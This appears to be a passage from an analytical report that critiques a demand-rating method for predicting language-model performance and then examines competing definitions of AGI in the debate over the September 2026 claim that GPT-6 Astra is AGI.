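The rule reduces confounding but does not remove it. A question rated 4 for both logic and mathematical knowledge counts towards both scales, so a model that reasons well but knows little mathematics would get too low a score for logic. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on which demands tend to occur together in their collection of questions.

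The scores are also less reliable at the extremes. The team defines ability as the area under the curve, which almost equals the level where the curve crosses 50% if a model gets nearly all the easiest questions right. For weak models, the two can differ a lot. For example, a gently sloping curve that crosses 50% at level 1 can have an area of about 1.9.

There are too few hard questions to test strong models. The best models tested still had a fair chance of success at level 5, so the rest of their curves is extrapolated. Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero by level 20 and give this assumed point half the weight in fitting the curve. OpenAI's o1 was the strongest model in the study, and the models of late 2026 are far better. Zhou and colleagues propose a further rubric that would divide the questions now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+.

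### Equal totals, different profiles

Suppose two systems take a test with equal numbers of questions at each level. In half of them the main demand is knowledge, and in the other half it is logic. These invented results follow the formula above:

| System and main demand | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, knowledge | 98% | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 81% |
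| A, logic | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 50% |
| B, knowledge | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 50% |
| B, logic | 98% | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 81% |

Systems A and B both score 65% in total, but A has an ability of 5 in knowledge and 3 in logic, while B has 3 in knowledge and 5 in logic. Someone choosing a system to answer medical questions should prefer A, but could not tell this from the total.

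The real profiles showed a similar contrast. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length did better at logic, mathematics and finding relevant information, even when they were fairly small. They also seemed better at understanding other minds, but that scale had only about 300 usable questions.

### What existing benchmarks measured

Zhou and colleagues took their questions from 63 tasks in the 20 benchmarks and compared the ratings with what each benchmark was supposed to measure. They looked for two faults. A benchmark lacks specificity if it also demands abilities it is not meant to test, and it lacks sensitivity if it does not cover a wide enough range of the ability it is meant to test.

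A set of civil service examination questions, described as a test of logical reasoning, also made considerable demands on nearly every other ability except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. Three benchmarks for reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty, so a model could improve a great deal at such reasoning without its score changing much.

These differences help explain why studies disagree about whether language models can reason. Microsoft's article on the method, *ADeLe*, says that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding.

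The team also found that atypicality, volume and unguessability could predict much of the models' success by themselves, and took this as a sign that the benchmarks partly measure things they shouldn't. That may be right, but atypicality and volume also tend to be high when a question demands more knowledge or reasoning. When the team removed all three from the full set of ratings, the predictions got only slightly worse, so it is hard to say how much of the models' success the three explain.

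### How good the predictions were

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to predict success from the 18 ratings and unguessability. They compared it with a small Llama model trained on the text of the questions and with a simpler method based on the words in each question.

The table reports AUROC, the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that a model got right than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. The figures are averages across the 15 models, with more weight for the stronger ones.

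| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Llama trained on the questions | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Words in the question | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The ratings-based predictor had no advantage on familiar tasks, but it was more accurate on new ones. The second result is more useful because people mostly want to know how a model will do on tasks that nobody has tested. The ratings-based predictor also trained in four seconds on a laptop chip, while the Llama predictor took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

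On new benchmarks, the figure was 0.826 for GPT-4o but only 0.710 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline on new benchmarks mainly to gaps in their collection, including a shortage of very hard questions. If so, predictions for current models would probably be poor until someone adds harder questions.

Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure probably comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which does not mean that 88% of the predictions were right. Accuracy would be a poor measure anyway, because o1 got 84% of the questions right, so predicting success every time would have been 84% accurate.

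### Depending on one model and on human difficulty

In this study, GPT-4o rated the demands, helped remove faulty questions, graded answers together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was one of the 15 models tested. The team dropped about 12% of the remaining questions because the two graders did not clearly agree about GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o was the most predictable model on familiar tasks. The filtering may have contributed, since it removed the questions on which GPT-4o's success was least clear.

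The ratings could also be partly circular. If GPT-4o gives high ratings to questions that it finds difficult, and similar models find the same questions difficult, the ratings will predict those models' failures even if they misdescribe the questions' demands. Zhou and colleagues can point to the human check, and they expect ratings to improve as language models do. Repeating the predictions with ratings from a different model, or from people, would test for circularity more directly. *Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, already uses GPT-4o's ratings on 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions.

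Another objection is that the scales describe human minds. The team drew them from research on animals and AI as well as on people, and left out working memory and processing speed because it thought they revealed little about machines. This answers only part of the objection, because the levels still depend on how few people could answer a question, and a question that few people can answer may be easy for a machine. For knowledge of social science, the models' success fell only gradually as the ratings rose. An obscure fact about history is difficult for most people because they have never read it, while a large language model probably has.

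GPT-4o also has to estimate atypicality without access to other models' training data. Although a low rating can help identify a common question, a high rating doesn't establish that the question was absent from a particular model's training data.

### When one question needs several abilities

An ability profile alone does not give the chance of success on a question that needs several abilities. Suppose the medical question required only level 5 knowledge and level 3 logic. System A would have a 50% chance of meeting each demand, while System B would have a 12% chance of meeting the knowledge demand and an 88% chance of meeting the logic demand.

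| Way of combining the two chances | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 50% | 32% |
| Multiplying them | 25% | 10% |

With the arithmetic mean, B's skill in logic fully makes up for its ignorance of medicine. Multiplying assumes that the system needs both abilities and that they fail independently.

Jo and Wilson (2026) discuss this choice in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*. Some of the models psychologists use assume that a test-taker needs every relevant skill. For example, working out 3 + 4 − 1 takes both addition and subtraction. Others assume that any one of several skills is enough, because there is more than one way to reach the answer. Both kinds allow for careless slips and lucky guesses. The right model can differ between questions, and a list of demand ratings doesn't indicate which applies.

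Zhou and colleagues tried predicting success by averaging 19 numbers, one for each demand and one for guessing. The arithmetic mean scored 0.741 and the geometric mean 0.738, which gives little reason to prefer either. A compromise between the two did slightly better, at 0.757. The arithmetic mean is also implausible for specialised questions, because with 19 numbers, total ignorance of medicine could lower the predicted chance of success by only about five percentage points.

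The random forest does not need a fixed rule for combining the demands, since it learns from data how they combine. That is a good reply if the aim is prediction, but it makes the explanation less clear, because the ability profile no longer determines the forecast.

### What successful prediction leaves open

The ratings could predict success without measuring 18 separate abilities. When the team used only five of the 18 scales plus unguessability, the AUROC for new benchmarks was 0.742, compared with 0.747 for the full set. A few good ratings of difficulty seem to account for most of the predictive power.

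Zhou and colleagues argue that two scales are distinct if someone can write a question that is high on one and low on the other. Most of the correlations between their scales were low or moderate. Both points show that questions can make different demands, but not that models have a separate ability to meet each one. Better evidence would come from training a model in one ability and checking whether its score on that scale rose more than its scores on the others, much as Jin and colleagues tested the link between following instructions and mathematics.

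Jo and Wilson argue that evaluators should state their theory of capability before they interpret any score. An ordinary average treats every question as equally informative and mistakes as random. Language models' mistakes often aren't random, since rewording a question can change the answer. Most benchmarks use only one wording, so a model's score reflects both its ability and how well that wording suits it. Jo and Wilson don't think any one theory is always right, and they offer a standard form on which evaluators can record their assumptions. Zhou and colleagues are unusually explicit about their assumptions, but none of their scales covers sensitivity to wording.

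Zhou and colleagues also do not say how a profile would show that a system was generally intelligent. One possibility comes from an earlier paper, *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021), which defines generality as comprehensive performance up to a given level of difficulty and measures it separately from capability. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their profiles could be used in such a measure, but someone would still have to decide how much generality and capability AGI requires.

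In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Salaudeen and colleagues ask evaluators to validate each claim separately. Reynolds describes their framework as linking measurements to particular claims, distinguishing several kinds of validity, and recognising that the people who make a claim may not have produced the measurement. By that standard, Zhou and colleagues have good evidence that their ratings help forecast answers to text questions. They have weaker evidence that a model's score for understanding other minds reflects social ability, and none that a profile of high scores would amount to AGI.

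Reynolds's warning about chains of separately supported inferences rests on projectibility, the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term for whether evidence from observed cases justifies a conclusion about unobserved ones. Suppose that every emerald examined so far is green. This is equally consistent with all emeralds being green and with the unexamined ones being blue. A tester therefore has to give reasons for expecting one pattern over the other.

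A chain of inferences from several studies can fail at any link in two ways. The studies may have tested different things, or they may have tested the same thing under conditions so different that the evidence doesn't carry over. Reynolds recommends recording what each study tested, on which cases, under what conditions, with what outcome and when, and then comparing the records at every link. He gives the real example of legal research software that its sellers advertised as free of made-up answers because of how they had built it. A later evaluation found such answers in more than 17% of queries.

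Demand ratings could help make some of these connections. They put questions from different benchmarks on common scales, and the results for new benchmarks directly test how well evidence from one benchmark applies to another. The ratings also keep details of each question that an average loses. But all the benchmarks in the study used text questions with definite answers, and the models had no search engine or human reviewer. To predict how well a law firm would do with a legal research product, evaluators would also need evidence of how search changes the model's answers and how often the lawyers notice its mistakes.

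## The September 2026 claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. Neither named a definition, test or threshold that Astra had met. Much of the argument that followed was about the term "AGI" rather than the model. Even Gary Marcus called Astra "pretty impressive" and apparently a genuine advance, according to a forum post by gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*.

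### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman hedged more than the headlines suggested. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. But he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and expected either the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross most people's threshold. His evidence was mainly Astra's skill at operating a computer and its ARC-AGI-3 score (62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness), but he did not explain why either would amount to AGI.

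Reporters supplied different definitions of AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported Brockman using another OpenAI wording, systems "generally smarter than humans". A system could meet the second definition and fail the first if enough valuable work is physical. A GDPval score would have been the most relevant evidence for the charter's definition, but OpenAI did not publish one for Astra. The second definition is no easier to apply. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans the system has to be smarter than, at what, and with which tools.

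OpenAI's leaders also disagreed. Huxiu reports that about a week before the briefing, chief executive Sam Altman said the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Chief research officer Mark Chen said it was 80% of the way there. Altman also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

Huang's post made the claim without qualification. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang was therefore not a disinterested judge, although, as The Next Web points out, none of this makes him wrong.

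He had also declared AGI in March, after the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang answered "I think it's now", and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep its value. The September post did not mention that test. Either AGI had arrived before Astra, or Huang had changed his definition since March without giving the new one.

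### Astra against the older tests

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. Astra had direct results on recent benchmarks, and OpenAI had reported most of them. They ranged from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The ARC-AGI-3 scores came from an independent tester.

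The comparison marks some of the oldest tests as having results only from earlier GPT models. These include the Turing test and the Lovelace test, in which a system has to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Applying those results to Astra is risky. Success in Jones and Bergen's Turing test experiment depended heavily on a model's manner, and Astra's greater ability doesn't show that it sounds more human. The Lovelace test depends on what the designers understand about a particular system, which could differ between models.

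The Society says Astra has not been directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The Society's list of historical proposals includes Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee. A language model would need a robot to attempt it. Whether that counts against Astra depends on the definition of AGI, since Google DeepMind's levels leave out physical tasks.

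The Society also warned against giving Astra credit for another system's work. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Someone using the charter's definition, which covers "systems", could reasonably count both models' work together, but Huang's and Brockman's remarks were about one model.

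### The case that AGI is already here

Some researchers think AGI arrived well before Astra. In 2026 Nature published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks titled "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen of the Turing test experiment.) Part of their evidence is that language models now pass the Turing test. Semafor reported in the spring that Mark Gubrud, the physicist who invented the term AGI, also thought it was already here.

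Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI earlier still, to the first large language models. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Predicting the next word of any text requires a lot of knowledge about the world, and a model that has learned to do it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks that nobody trained it for. On this view, progress since then has improved systems that were already general.

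This use of "general" is coherent and close to Gignac's proposal that AGI could exist at any level of ability. But few people would care whether AGI had arrived if a barely articulate program could qualify. The investors and governments who follow the question want to know about systems that can do what people do.

Other pioneers of the field disagree for reasons that have little to do with skill. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Ben Goertzel said that Astra lacks a creative spark and does nothing he could not do himself, only faster. His second point is a strange objection to a claim of human-level intelligence, because a system can meet that standard without doing anything a human cannot.

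Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answered the Nature comment in the same journal and at greater length online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that people who announce its arrival have weakened the term to mean good benchmark scores or economically useful work.

Their point about benchmarks is sound, because companies can train for a popular test without improving much outside it. Their history is less convincing. Gubrud's 1997 definition, the earliest known, was about replacing people in industrial and military operations, so an economic definition is not a recent corruption. They also cite Legg and Hutter's definition as a statement of the original standard, but then criticise definitions based only on behaviour, which include Legg and Hutter's.

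Quattrociocchi and colleagues' best argument is that people and models can give the same answer for different reasons. In a study of judgements about news sources, models often agreed with people on how reliable a source was, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models tended to stay confident. This difference matters to anyone relying on the models, but a behavioural test could detect it by asking for confidence as well as a verdict. The finding therefore supports broadening behavioural tests more than abandoning them.

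Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but companies may be slow to adopt even a very capable system. They also play down AI's solutions to Erdős problems, a collection of open questions in mathematics, arguing that AI rapidly recombined known techniques and that some of the problems were merely obscure. The objection about obscurity does not apply to Navier–Stokes, which is a well-known problem.

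### Ten tasks fixed in advance

Marcus has at least committed himself to a test. In Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do much the same with a new novel.
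3. Write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, on the same terms.
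9. Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery, on the same terms.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges decides whether AI has succeeded. If it has, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses, and if it hasn't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Marcus and Brundage agreed on the tasks, pass mark, deadline and judging method before anyone had seen Astra, so neither can adjust them to suit the result.

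The pass mark is very high for a test of *general* intelligence. An AI that did everything except tasks 7, 8 and 9 would score seven and fail, so passing requires at least one feat that hardly any person ever achieves. A reader of Marcus and Brundage's post objected that these three tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The plural "AI systems" in the wording also seems to allow one system to write the screenplay and another to check the proofs. That would be fine for settling a bet about AI progress, but it would leave open whether any single system was general.

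Marcus says Astra meets one or two of the ten tasks, according to the news summary *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, and no other count is available. The public evidence roughly fits his count. ARC-AGI-3 resembles task 4 and the Navier–Stokes work resembles task 10, although the tasks require handling almost any game and arbitrary proofs, respectively. But Marcus is a party to the bet, and no verdict from the panel has been reported.

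The consulting firm Forrester had also fixed a definition early but came to the opposite conclusion. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that Astra reaches the first of four stages of AGI under the definition the firm had published 13 months earlier. Fixing a definition in advance stops people from changing it to suit the result, but it doesn't resolve disagreements between people who started with different definitions.

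### A framework for judging definitions

Aguilera Briones proposed a way to compare the definitions themselves in June 2026, three months before Astra's release. The framework, called DAF-AGI, is meant for governments and others who have to decide whether a definition is good enough to settle a public claim. It rates each definition as high, partial or low on five questions:

- **Test:** could competent people apply it and agree on the result?
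- **Breadth:** does it require ability across very different areas, fixed beforehand?
- **Autonomy:** does it specify whether a system must set its own goals, or whether responding to prompts is enough?
- **Comparison:** does it specify whom or what the system has to match?
- **Stability:** will a result mean the same thing after the test is revised?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who can change the rules. Aguilera Briones does not add up the ratings because a total would hide the disagreements.

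He then tried the framework on a claim he had composed from common arguments, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Type of definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Can pass |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
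| DeepMind's 2023 levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | Only "Emerging" |
| The 2025 test battery | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Fails |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Fails |

(A sixth position, that no single definition is possible or desirable, gives no verdict.)

The claim could pass only under the first definition, which has the lowest ratings. Aguilera Briones traces its appeal to the phrase "well-educated adult". The 2025 battery uses the same phrase but requires a system to match such an adult in all ten abilities, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Someone who checks only the tasks a model does well gives the claim the prestige of this stricter standard, even though the model has not met it.

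This is a good diagnosis, but other people need to rate the definitions too. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, and he says nobody has tested whether others would give the same ratings. Some look generous. He rates the 2025 battery "high" for having a test with reproducible results, yet Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders to arrive at different totals. He also rates it "high" for its comparison group, although Hendrycks and colleagues reported no trial of the full battery on people.

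The verdicts are also out of date because they rest on sources from 2024 and 2025. The "fail" under Chollet's definition was based on the best entry's score of 24% in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition. By November 2026, ARC Prize's results page listed OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on the same version of the test. ARC Prize does not accept a high score as proof of AGI, so on this evidence the best models no longer fail Chollet's definition but can't be said to meet it either. Nobody has published a result for Astra on the 2025 battery. Reasons for doubting a claim about Astra would have to come from new tests.

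The audit of interests applies more directly to September's statements, since one came from the company that made Astra and the other from its main chip supplier. The public terms of OpenAI's 2026 deal with Microsoft do not specify whether the expert panel meant to verify a declaration of AGI still has a role. Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft deal and was now more of a mission or even spiritual concept. His answer makes the announcement easier to understand, but it also means there is no procedure for showing that the announcement is wrong.

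### Several quantities or one blurred line

One explanation for the disagreement about Astra, which Aguilera Briones accepts, is that "AGI" names several different quantities. In his view, DeepMind's levels, the 2025 battery and ARC each measure something different. More evidence about what a model can do won't settle which of them matters.

Brockman's remarks suggest the second, that AGI is a single concept with a vague boundary, like "tall" or "middle-aged". On this view, nobody needed a precise definition when every system was obviously far short of AGI. Now that some systems are close, people notice that they had drawn the line in slightly different places. The dispute should fade as models improve.

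If Bach and Agüera y Arcas disagreed only about where the threshold for AGI lies, they could still rank AI systems in the same order, just as people who disagree about who counts as tall can agree on who is taller. However, they could not agree on an order. Training a model on more text brings it closer to AGI if AGI is measured by the range of things a system can do, but not if it is measured by how much a system can learn from little data. They disagree about what to measure, which favours the first reading.

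The second reading explains the timing. When OpenAI was founded in 2015, no system came close to meeting any of these definitions, so it hardly mattered which one people had in mind. Test scores in different subjects also tend to rise together, and a future system might satisfy every definition at once. Huxiu argues that the dispute proves AGI has not arrived, since crossing a real threshold would end the argument. That follows only if there is a single threshold. If there are several, a system can pass one while falling well short of another, and people can keep arguing however far it exceeds the first.
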